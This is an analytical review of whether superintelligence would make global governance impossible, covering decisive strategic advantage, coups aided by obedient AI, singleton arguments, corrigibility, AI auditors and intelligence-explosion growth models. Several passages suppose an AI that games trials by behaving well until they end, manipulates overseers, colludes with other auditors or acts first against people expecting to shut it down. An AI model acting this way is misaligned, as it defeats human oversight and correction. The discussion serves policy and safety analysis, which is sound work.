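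Being 64 times as capable does not mean being 64 times as powerful, and it is unclear what "64 times as capable" would measure. It could mean having 64 times as many AI researchers, who may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish, or better military planning, which would not increase the number of missiles.

The size of the leader matters too. In the same discussion of Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. If its productivity rose 1,000-fold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. A 10,000-fold rise would make it equivalent to a ten-trillion-dollar economy, when the world produced roughly eighty trillion dollars a year. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets than the firm was to plunder the world. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could be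 decisive if it took most of the world by surprise. If research ability suddenly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might then have 90 per cent.

Nuclear deterrence is the clearest example of how the ratio can mislead. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines can do unbearable damage to an opponent that out-thinks it in every way, until the opponent learns to find the submarines or shoot down the missiles. The opponent might fail to do either with a factor of 64, but succeed with a factor of 2 in the right technology. In a November 2026 podcast, Forethought discussed one such technology, SpaceX's Starship rocket, which could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity. That might let the country put missile interceptors in orbit and keep rivals out of space. The rivals could respond by jamming, hacking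 or striking launch sites. The researcher Avi Parrack expected the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

### Davidson on power between and within states

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson examines whether a country could get a decisive strategic advantage without threatening anyone, just by outgrowing everyone else. He notes that economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, so if two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between their economies stays fixed. AGI could change this by letting a country turn its output into more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, so bigger economies would grow faster.

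In Davidson's simplified model, a country's output at time t is Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its starting output and k sets the pace of growth. If k = 1 and two isolated countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, then at t = 0.4 the larger produces 10 and the smaller about 1.7. At t = 0.49 they produce 100 and about 2. Although both countries follow the same equation, the larger one has gone from producing twice as much as the smaller to producing about fifty times as much.

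Davidson lists reasons why the world might not behave like this. Countries trade, so those left behind could form a bloc and grow together. To outgrow them, the leader would need more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, although it and its allies together already have more than half. The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would earn more by hiring out their systems abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might teach workers in Germany to build advanced robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

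RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) supports the view that both outcomes are possible. Its simulations, run under very different assumptions, show two patterns. In one, the spread of technology and the slowness of moving capital erode an early lead. In the other, feedback passes a threshold and a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. This can happen even without recursive self-improvement, if profits pay for infrastructure that rivals can't match. Whether one power comes to dominate therefore depends on circumstances, and followers do much better if they act while the gap is small.

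Power could also concentrate inside a state. Davidson told the European Center for Populism Studies that rulers have always depended on hundreds or thousands of people to carry out their orders. Soldiers must refuse illegal orders, and officials can question or delay doubtful ones. AI systems could instead be built for "complete obedience", giving a president, a general or a company's chief executive a huge workforce that never refuses. Davidson therefore wants any AI that replaces officials to be built to refuse some instructions, and he wants companies to disclose much more about how they build and test their systems.

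This danger does not require a singleton, since rulers in several rival countries could gain obedient workforces at the same time. They could still make treaties with each other, as dictators have done, but their citizens would have little say in those treaties. Concentration of power within countries and concentration between them could also reinforce each other. A group that staged a coup with the help of obedient AI could block the exports that let other countries copy technology, and Davidson thinks this is one of the likelier ways for a country to outgrow the rest.

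In a later essay for Forethought, Davidson asks what countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea could do if the United States were heading for 99 per cent of world output. He advises them to use their leverage early. They could supply chips and host data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best AI, and turn to China if the United States refused. They could also demand kill switches that would let allies disable American data centres if the United States broke its word.

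As a last resort, these countries could insist on a superintelligence that refuses to help the United States attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. A machine would then enforce a binding rule on the strongest state in the world. This comes close to a kind of singleton that Bostrom describes, which guarantees a few background conditions and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. Davidson admits that the sacrifice might look insane. The United States would have to hand power permanently to an AI that no later government could retrain or switch off. To verify the arrangement, other countries would have to judge who would win a civil war between the AI and the people trying to remove it.

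Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, are more hopeful about middle powers. They think these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting the best AI to their governments and economies. If they are right, the country with the best model might not be the one that uses it best, which is another reason to distinguish capability from power. But their view assumes that middle powers can still get the best models, and Davidson fears they could lose that access.

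### The argument that nobody could rule for long

In "God Hates Singletons", Wolf Tivy, an editor-at-large of Palladium, argues against the idea of a singleton, a single ruling agent. He says the idea assumes recursive self-improvement. It also assumes that better technology centralises power, because strong agents dominate weak ones and scale helps them do so. Tivy finds the first assumption speculative, but his main objection is that no agent could hold so much power and remain stable and unified. He sees the singleton as a post-human version of an Enlightenment ideal, the rational world-state that uses science to create an immortal utopia. He thinks both are impossible because minds and states are always internally divided.

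The comparison fits Kojève's universalism better than Kant's. Kojève's universal state is close to what Tivy attacks, but Kant's federation of separate states needs much less internal unity.

Tivy's first argument is that successful values undermine themselves. A value depends on assumptions about the world, and an agent that acts on the value changes the world until the assumptions no longer hold. His example is liberty in America, which he thinks was a clear idea in the eighteenth century but has become ambiguous and sometimes harmful through its own success. A superintelligence would change the world much faster, so its values would go out of date sooner.

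This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to fix an AI's goals forever. Political orders usually deal with it by changing their rules. The United States has amended its constitution 27 times and is still governed under it. A treaty on AI would face the same problem, since a limit on chips would become less effective as programmers learned to do more with fewer chips. The treaty's members would need a procedure for revising the limit, but they wouldn't need to agree about liberty.

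Tivy's second reason is that any large agent has to divide its work among parts, and the parts develop interests of their own. Armies, intelligence agencies, industries and cities compete for resources even when they share ultimate values. An outside enemy can force them to cooperate, but a ruler of the whole world has no outside enemy. Tivy expects the parts to fight each other, and the fighting to destroy any value that doesn't help them win.

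Davidson raises a similar worry about coalitions. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology or a strong government could stop this. Tivy's view also has some historical support. Roman writers blamed their republic's civil wars on the destruction of Carthage in 146 BC, which removed the enemy that had kept Romans united. But Rome still dominated the Mediterranean for centuries after those wars, so an order can be full of conflict and last long enough to matter greatly to the people living under it.

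Bostrom never claimed that a singleton had to be free of conflict, either. He wrote in 2005 that it "need not be monolithic" and could contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom (1998) had already said in the email *Re: SI: Singleton and programming* that the idea "does not imply a unity of mind". Tivy's argument works against one perfectly coherent mind, and perhaps against an AI that must keep its original goals forever, but it works less well against a world republic with parties, courts and quarrelling provinces.

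### What Gödel and Löb proved

Tivy's third argument is mathematical. For about twenty years, Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to design an AI that could be proven to keep its goals and cooperate with copies of itself. They failed, and Tivy thinks this is because of limits on self-knowledge established by several theorems, including those of Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb.

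A formal system derives theorems from axioms by fixed rules. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that if such a system is consistent and can express ordinary arithmetic, it cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem shows that if the system can prove "if P is provable here, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that includes the general principle that whatever it proves is true can therefore prove every statement, which makes it inconsistent.

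Suppose an AI rewrites itself, but accepts a new version only after proving that the new version will act safely. If both versions reason with the same axioms, Löb's theorem implies that the old one cannot prove that whatever the new one proves safe really is safe. The AI could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

None of this implies political instability. Gödel's theorem means that a consistent system cannot prove it will never contradict itself, but it doesn't follow that the system will. A stronger system can sometimes supply the missing proof. Governments have never had proofs of their own stability. They rely on evidence, habit, and outsiders who check what they do. If the lack of a proof made an order unstable, every state and company would be unstable too, not just a singleton.

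Löb's theorem can even help AIs cooperate. Tivy mentions the hope that two AIs could read each other's code and each prove that the other would cooperate. Suppose each is programmed to cooperate if, and only if, it finds such a proof, and let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P were provable, each would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate. The AIs' shared formal system can verify this reasoning, so it proves "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves P, and both AIs cooperate. Real AI systems are far less simple, but the theorem itself does not prevent this kind of cooperation.

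The mathematics does count against a permanent guarantee. Without proof, an AI has to accept some risk each time it rewrites itself. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting its goals, the goals would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. That is alarming if nobody can correct the AI afterwards. People who govern by treaty can tolerate a much higher error rate, as long as they notice their mistakes and can still fix them.

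### Too much unity and too little

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig describes a future between these two extremes. In *The problem of superintelligence: political, not technological*, he says he thinks the usual question of how to control what a superintelligence will do depends on doubtful assumptions about how intelligent agents behave. He also thinks attempts at control might cause the catastrophe they were supposed to prevent. This is conceivable, since an AI that expected people to shut it down might act against them first. Totschnig expects the real task to be peaceful coexistence among intelligent agents in "a situation of mutual vulnerability".

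The argument depends on the vulnerability being mutual. If people and machines could seriously harm each other, both would have reason to bargain, as nuclear powers do. A machine with a decisive strategic advantage would have no need to bargain, because only people would be vulnerable. Totschnig's politics is therefore possible only if nobody has gained that kind of lead. Preventing such a lead may itself require agreements on AI, made while the leads are still short.

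The singleton argument and Tivy's argument can both serve as reasons why humanity will never govern itself, but they contradict each other, so they can't be combined into a stronger case. According to the first, superintelligence produces so much unity that one agency rules permanently and shuts everyone else out. According to the second, no agency can stay united, so permanent rule by anyone is impossible. If Tivy is right, a machine singleton would eventually break up and could not exclude shared government forever. If a machine could stay in power permanently, then Tivy is wrong that large orders must fall apart, and one of the main objections to a lasting human order fails.

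The two arguments can be combined only in a weaker form. A superintelligence might dominate the world just long enough to destroy human institutions, then split into warring parts. Tivy comes close to predicting this, since he thinks AGI will cause human extinction if it works, and that its successors will live by the law of the jungle. But in that case the threat to self-government comes from the takeover, and the later split makes no difference to the people already displaced.

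Tivy is less fatalistic about the period before any takeover than his title suggests. He says it may be quite prudent to slow AI down by limiting the growth of computing power, and recommends governing "for stability and relative continuity". He doesn't explain how one country could do this while its rivals kept building. He thinks institutions can keep only "a sort of temporary peace" among competing powers. A temporary peace might be enough for such a slowdown, though.

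## The argument that people cannot govern what they cannot understand

The arguments about singletons concern who would win a struggle for power. People might also lose control of their affairs without a struggle, if they came to depend on machines whose decisions they couldn't understand. As Park (2026) writes in *Automation Without Understanding*, "A system that nobody understands is a system that nobody can govern."

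Legislators regulate vaccines and nuclear reactors without understanding how either works, but they can ask people who do. The argument must therefore be that with superintelligence there would be nobody to ask. Tony Rost makes this version of the argument in a 2026 paper on what Rost calls cognitive comparability. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A minister may know far more than a voter, but the voter could in principle follow the minister's reasons. Theorists never had to state this assumption because it has always held.

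### A superintelligence with limited powers

Rost tests the assumption on a deliberately modest proposal. An AI far more capable than any person or institution would get one defined job, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. National and local governments would keep every other power. They could override, suspend or replace the AI, and would have to renew its mandate periodically. Rost also supposes that the AI is at least trying to do its job, so any remaining failures come from the gap in ability.

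Rost judges the proposal by six standards, and tries each one first on an institution run by people.

Legitimacy is the right to rule. Rost relies mainly on John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires those in power to justify their decisions in terms that all reasonable citizens could accept. The example from human government is *State v. Loomis* (2016), which concerned COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether an offender will commit further crimes. The company kept the program's workings secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court required warnings about the program's limitations and let judges use it to inform sentences but not to determine them.

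COMPAS is opaque, but a statistician who saw the code could understand it. Rost distinguishes this from incomprehensibility, where people have full access to the reasoning and still can't follow it. Better research tools might remove opacity, but Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible, because its advantage would come from thinking in ways that people can't. Rost also considers Joseph Raz's less demanding theory, on which an authority is legitimate if its directions help people do what they already have reason to do. Citizens could judge that by results. But a superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it, and it might influence the measures people used to judge it.

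An accountable body discloses what it does, answers questions and faces penalties. Central banks publish minutes, their governors testify to legislatures, and politicians choose the next governor. If the minutes are uninformative, legislators can still question the governor. Rost argues that all three checks would weaken together under a superintelligence, because each requires overseers who can judge the work.

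Corrigibility means accepting correction and shutdown. In an emergency the Romans could appoint a dictator for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. He cared what the people around him thought, and they could punish him for staying in office. A superintelligence would need either values that led it to accept correction or a design it couldn't get around, and nobody has shown how to secure either at that level of ability. Rost leaves open that it might decide for itself to accept correction, since it would govern better if people trusted it.

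Under the philosopher Philip Pettit's standard of non-domination, people are unfree if somebody has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. The European Commission is unelected and regulates whole countries, but national experts, courts, the European Parliament and the member governments can all obstruct it. A superintelligence's power to interfere would come from its capability alone, so rewriting its mandate wouldn't take that power away.

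Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher authority should act only where lower ones can't do the job. National parliaments in the European Union have eight weeks to object to a draft law, and if the objections reach a third of the votes, the Commission must reconsider. Twelve parliaments reached that threshold in 2012 over a regulation on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew the regulation, but said this was because it lacked support among governments. A superintelligence would do almost any job better than a national government, so legislatures would be tempted to keep giving it more jobs. Emergencies would also lead it to exceed its mandate, whose limits would be vague in any case.

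A resilient system keeps working when one part fails. Before the 2008 financial crisis, national supervisors worked separately and nobody watched the system as a whole. Reformers later added overlapping safeguards, although the Financial Stability Board still cannot enforce its standards. A single superintelligent authority would concentrate the risk of failure in one place.

### The four failures

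Rost argues that the proposal fails on legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience, however engineers build the AI. Rost thinks better institutions might fix the failures on subsidiarity and resilience. For example, independent reviewers could police the limits of the mandate, and several AIs could replace one. The failures on legitimacy and non-domination would need new political theory. Rost classes the problems with accountability and corrigibility as contingent because they depend on current technology.

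This classification is hard to maintain. If engineers learned to make a superintelligence reliably accept correction, its overseers would control its power, and much of what Pettit defines as domination would disappear. So the failure of non-domination seems to depend on the same unsolved technical problem as corrigibility.

Legitimacy would fail only if the machine were really incomprehensible, and Rost accepts that the failure would become a technical matter if opacity turned out to be the cause. Even opacity may not always undermine legitimacy. Danaher had earlier argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* that the opacity of government by algorithm threatens the legitimacy of public decisions. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity removes legitimacy only where it leads to violations of the public's rights or of what the public is owed.

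People can also check many answers that they could not have found. Discovering that 8,051 is 83 times 97 takes some effort, but anybody can confirm it in a minute. Parts of treaty inspection, one of Rost's examples, work the same way. If an AI found a hidden data centre by combining satellite images with electricity records by a method nobody could follow, inspectors could still drive there and look. They couldn't so easily check its assurance that no other sites existed, or its advice on which treaty would work best over fifty years.

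Rost also answers the objection that the result was inevitable, since the standards come from democratic theory and the machine is by definition beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the same standards gave mixed results when applied to existing institutions. But people run all of those institutions, so the mixed results don't show that a superintelligence could ever have passed the test of public reason. Rost doesn't claim to have proved an impossibility, and leaves open whether the failures are hard limits or problems that better design could solve.

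### Rule by AI and rule over AI

Even if a superintelligence could not legitimately govern people, people might still be able to govern a superintelligence. In *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between ‘Governance of AI’*, Erman and Furendal (2023) distinguish governance *by* AI from governance *of* AI. They think a parliament could delegate some tasks to an AI, much as it delegates welfare claims to an agency. But they doubt that an AI could legitimately set a community's aims, even if it made better decisions, because those who must obey the rules should take part in making them as equals.

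Rost's paper mainly supports the conclusion about rule by AI. It evaluates a plan to put a machine in office, and the obvious response to the plan's failures is to reject the plan, perhaps by banning such arrangements in a treaty. The claim that global governance would be impossible depends on the other conclusion, that people couldn't keep a superintelligence under their rules. Rost's discussion of corrigibility gives that conclusion some support, but Rost thinks research might solve the problem.

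*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues more directly for the other conclusion. Licensing, liability and sanctions rely on the state's ability to compel obedience, and a superintelligence might predict and block attempts to limit it, or manipulate people into giving in. This argument is more about power than understanding. Prison guards can hold a mathematician whose work they can't follow, but they would have more trouble with a prisoner who could talk them into opening the gate. Whether an AI could do the equivalent depends partly on its intelligence, but also on whom it can talk to and what equipment it can access.

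AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, already cause a milder form of the problem. Overseers have to watch them in real time and override them when necessary. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that this is difficult when agents act at superhuman speed, interact with one another and reason in ways that people only partly understand. Kill-switches may not help once an agent has done something irreversible. Requiring agents to wait for approval before any irreversible step would reduce the danger even if people understood them no better, but it would make them slower and less useful.

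Rules can also apply before superintelligence exists, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Officials enforcing these rules would mostly need to understand people, buildings and chips.

### How people oversee experts

People often supervise experts whose knowledge they can't match. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court had to decide what doctors must tell patients about the risks of a treatment. The Scottish courts had largely left this to the profession, asking whether a responsible body of doctors would have said the same. The Supreme Court held that doctors' expertise settles what the risks are, but not whether a patient is entitled to hear about them. Doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to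 think significant. The judgment recalls an earlier case about a roughly one per cent risk that chickenpox in pregnancy would cause brain damage, which a doctor might think insubstantial but the mother might not.

The judges could decide this without being doctors because it was a question about rights. Similarly, AI could estimate the risks while people decided which ones to take. But a court can hear from doctors who disagree, and a patient can get a second opinion. If one machine were the only source of the estimates, it could steer the decision through what it included or left out.

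Legislators judge central banks partly by results. They don't need to understand the bank's models to see that inflation is eight per cent when the target is two. Rost objects that overseers of a superintelligence might see an outcome without being able to tell what caused it. That is already true of inflation to some extent, yet central banks remain accountable. A more serious difference is that people who judged a superintelligence by results might be unable to recover from a mistake, whereas a country can live through several years of high inflation and then appoint a new governor.

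Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. They rely on trials to tell whether a drug is safe and effective, and about half of the drugs that reach the final stage of testing fail there. One large trial gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. When those taking the supplements developed more cancer and died more often than those who were not, the researchers stopped the trial early without needing to know why the supplements did harm.

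Some writers conclude that hospitals should judge medical AI by accuracy alone, and that insisting on systems doctors can interpret could be a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretability against this view, partly because clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't. Partial understanding can also be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate.

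But a superintelligence, unlike a drug, might be able to tell that it is in a trial, and it could behave well until the trial ended. Regulators also could not give a superintelligence control of half the world and use the other half for comparison.

Courts, banks and hospitals also benefit from people inside them who object. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) describes human institutions as places where officials with different views and incentives oppose one another, and argues that a liberal state depends on this resistance. For example, if a central bank governor wanted to deceive parliament, colleagues who knew the truth could expose the plan. An AI authority staffed by copies of one system might have no one inside it who would do this.

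### AI advisers and auditors

People might get a second opinion from other AI systems. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. Agreement would then no longer be good evidence that the deal was acceptable. They suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an AI guardian approved the transaction.

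Governments could use auditors in a similar way. One AI would look for faults in another's work, and people would judge the points on which the two AIs disagreed, as jurors do when each side calls an expert witness. This could work because it is usually easier to follow an objection than to discover it. It would fail if the dispute was too difficult for people to judge, or if the AIs colluded.

Auditors could also share weaknesses. Suppose each of three auditors misses a dangerous flaw one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand, but if similar training has given them the same blind spot, all three miss it one time in ten, as often as a single auditor would. Auditors from rival countries would probably be more independent than three from one company. Governments that distrusted each other would each want their own auditor anyway, so in this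 respect their rivalry could make a treaty easier to enforce.

Park proposes a check that requires less trust in the auditor. An AI would have to state its most important claims in a formal language and attach proofs that independent software could verify. People could then rely on a proof without believing the AI's own account of it. Park admits that a valid proof may still rest on false premises or answer the wrong question, and that people who know the subject must write and read the formal statements.

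In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians published a verification the same day. But according to Park, one team used an automated system to translate the disproof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the system filled gaps with placeholders that passed the software's checks but proved nothing. Another team completed a translation, but only by assuming two of the deepest results it needed without proving them.

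Formal proofs would suit some parts of a treaty better than others. An AI might be able to prove that a program stays within a fixed limit on computing operations. It would be much harder to state formally, let alone prove, that a policy was fair to the countries bound by it.

### What good policy would require

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask what good policy would look like during a transition to superintelligence, and so assume that policy would still be possible. They also assume that superintelligence will arrive this century, and invite readers who doubt this to treat the paper as an intellectual exercise.

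Bostrom and colleagues designed their method to be useful to people with different politics. They ask how the special circumstances of superintelligence should change the weight a person now gives to a goal such as economic equality. They call the approach a "vector field" because it gives a direction of change from each starting point instead of one destination for everyone. For example, they calculate that five per cent of world output could pay everyone $40,000 a year if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, which would take about six doublings. The case for a basic income would then be stronger than it is today, even for people who now give equality little weight.

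They group their criteria under four headings. Efficiency includes developing AI safely and preventing catastrophic failures of coordination, if necessary by drastic means such as intensive global surveillance. Allocation includes giving a share of the benefits to everyone exposed to the risk, whether or not they agreed to it. Under population, they ask how to prevent the mistreatment of digital minds and how elections could work if voters could copy themselves.

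The last heading, process, comes closest to Rost's concerns. The people in charge of the transition would need wisdom, technical understanding and the ability to reason from first principles. They would have to make decisions quickly, carry them out worldwide, and adapt laws and norms that no longer fit.

Rost argues that overseers eventually fall so far behind that the usual checks stop working. Bostrom and colleagues treat understanding as a matter of degree. They say that a leader who sees AI as a black box, about which experts issue cryptic and conflicting statements, is probably at a disadvantage compared with one who roughly knows how it works. Such a leader can still govern. But Bostrom and colleagues also consider a future in which ordinary people's interventions only make political outcomes worse, and taking part in politics seems "quaint and perverse".

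They don't show that any government could meet their criteria, so their paper can't refute the impossibility claim. But it does make the claim easier to test, because anyone who thinks governance is impossible can say which criterion no institution could satisfy, and why. They suggest that governments that couldn't decide fast enough might instead slow AI development to a pace their procedures could handle. This would also give researchers more time to study each system before a more capable one replaced it.

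## How fast AI could improve itself

A government that wanted to slow AI to the pace of its own procedures would first need a rough estimate of how fast AI would otherwise advance. Whether superintelligence would make global governance impossible depends on the same estimate, since superintelligence can outpace institutions only if the take-off is shorter than their response time. Nobody has observed a take-off, so forecasters extrapolate from recent trends in AI and from the history of other technologies.

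### A century in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will probably produce a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. To show what that would mean for decisions, they imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast, with people still thinking at their normal speed. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev.

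Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year worldwide. When MacAskill and Moorhouse made their estimate, the computation used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Together these trends raised "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms, more than tenfold a year. The cost of running an AI of fixed ability was also falling about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips available to run AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If both of these gains went entirely into running more copies, the number of AIs doing research could grow 25-fold a year.

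That growth has little effect on total research while AI contributes only a small part of it. Once AI contributes as much as people do, the total starts to grow at roughly AI's rate instead of 4 per cent.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then ask how many researchers it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. They use a standard formula from growth economics, in which technology grows at a rate proportional to S^0.75 × A^(−2.4). S is the number of researchers, and its exponent is below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. A is the current level of technology, and its exponent is negative because ideas get harder to find. To make technology advance ten times as fast, the world would need 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as many researchers. To keep up that pace for a decade, their number would also have to grow by 40 per cent a year instead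 of 4, which multiplies it by another 29. The total increase over the decade is roughly 600-fold, or about one doubling a year.

Even in their conservative scenario, where training runs stop growing and there is no feedback loop, AI research effort grows fivefold a year. Over ten years that is a ten-million-fold increase, enough for three hundred years of progress.

This large margin for error depends on the formula. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try one in which progress rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers. This might happen if extra researchers soon had nothing to do except wait for experiments that must run one after another. The ten-million-fold increase then raises technological growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year. That is still thirteen times as fast, but the formula ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They admit that the case "no longer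 seems clear" when this is included. They reply that mathematics and computer science, which need few physical experiments, could raise the average, and that AI could design much better experiments and robots could run more of them.

### Problems that later AI could not solve

MacAskill and Moorhouse think people can leave some problems for more capable AI to solve. For example, there is little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find in an afternoon. But other problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then also control the superintelligence that everyone else had hoped would restrain the group.

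In other cases, the opportunity to act expires. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much, because the negotiators would still be people. Politicians and chief executives also serve for years, so whoever is in office when the take-off starts may make most of the decisions. Rules written now for autonomous weapons or outer space could still be in force at that point. The main space treaty has lasted almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

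The most important opportunity for global governance exists only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. The United States and China could each promise that, if it gets there first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a state should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. This reason to share weakens as a state becomes confident of winning and is gone once it has won, so the opportunity could disappear well before superintelligence arrives. The winner could also break its promise with impunity, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making the promise binding would be very hard.

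### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and methods of using a trained model. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, but factories then need many months to adopt the designs and produce enough of the new chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories, but a new chip factory takes years to build.

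They expect the loops to start in that order. If better software is enough to sustain accelerating progress, they call the result a software explosion. If AI also has to improve chip designs, it is an AI-technology explosion, and if it has to automate the factories as well, a full-stack explosion. They put the chance that software is enough at about 50 per cent, rising to about 75 per cent with chip design and 90 per cent with production. These estimates leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

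The most likely kind of acceleration therefore also has the longest delays. An explosion that depends on new factories is worth taking seriously even if software alone could not drive one, although governments would see the factories being built.

Each type of explosion would also involve different countries. A software explosion would probably start in the United States, among the few owners of the best algorithms and chips. An AI-technology explosion would also involve chip-industry countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and a full-stack explosion could give China and the Gulf states a large role. A treaty would need more members in the slower cases, but they would have more time to negotiate.

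### Returns to research

Whether a loop accelerates depends on a number economists call *r*. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill define it as the number of times output doubles when cumulative research doubles. Cumulative research is all the work done so far, so 200 people working for a year add as much as 100 people working for two. Software "doubles" when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good AI, or when it improves in another way that is just as useful for research.

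Let R be cumulative research and S the level of software, so that S = R^r. Once AI does all the research, research accumulates at a rate set by the level of software, dR/dt = S. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one, but the AI does research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last, which means that doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if r is below 1.

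Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as good, and they take the following times.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 3 weeks | 26 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 7 years | 321 months |

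Lowering r from 2 to 0.7 lengthens the take-off from less than two years to almost 27 years. If r stayed at 2 forever, the model would produce infinitely many doublings within 21 months. That can't happen, so r must eventually fall as software approaches physical limits.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that r will be about 1.2 when AI first automates its own research. They start from an estimate of 1.4 by the research group Epoch AI, based on how efficiently programs learned to classify images. They double this because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, then raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after a model's main training. They lower it to 3 because their scenario has no growth in chips for experiments, and to 1.7 because researchers would lose the easy discoveries that come with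 each new scale of hardware. The last reduction, to 1.2, is because returns tend to worsen over time.

Several of these adjustments are guesses, and Davidson and Houlden allow r to range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes six months, the ten doublings would take between 15 months (at r = 3.6) and nearly 9,000 years (at r = 0.4).

The starting speed matters as well. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that fully automated research would go about eight times as fast, so the first doubling would take about 11 days. Starting at that speed, the ten doublings take only 20 months even if r is 0.7, so progress can slow down throughout and still be too fast for most legislatures.

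In their own, more complicated simulations, they find about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into one. They don't expect thirty years of progress in one year without a radically new kind of AI. They call all this a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in the exact figures.

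### Chips and experiments

The simple formula assumes that more thinking always produces proportionately more research. But AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, which requires chips. A million AI researchers sharing the chips that a thousand people use today might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Davidson and Houlden allow for this and for duplicated work, which makes r less important. With their middle values for both and a first doubling of six months, the ten doublings would take about 39 months at r = 2 and 93 months at r = 0.7, instead of 20 and 321 months. They also cite interviews in which AI researchers said they would make progress about 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. If so, having fewer chips slows progress, but much less than proportionally. These estimates may not hold for far larger changes, such as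 a thousand times as many researchers for each chip.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, also examine the delay caused by training each new model from scratch, which takes months. They think AI could find ways around both problems. A post about the paper points out that better algorithms have already made experiments and training runs more efficient. If this continued, the delays would shrink as software improved.

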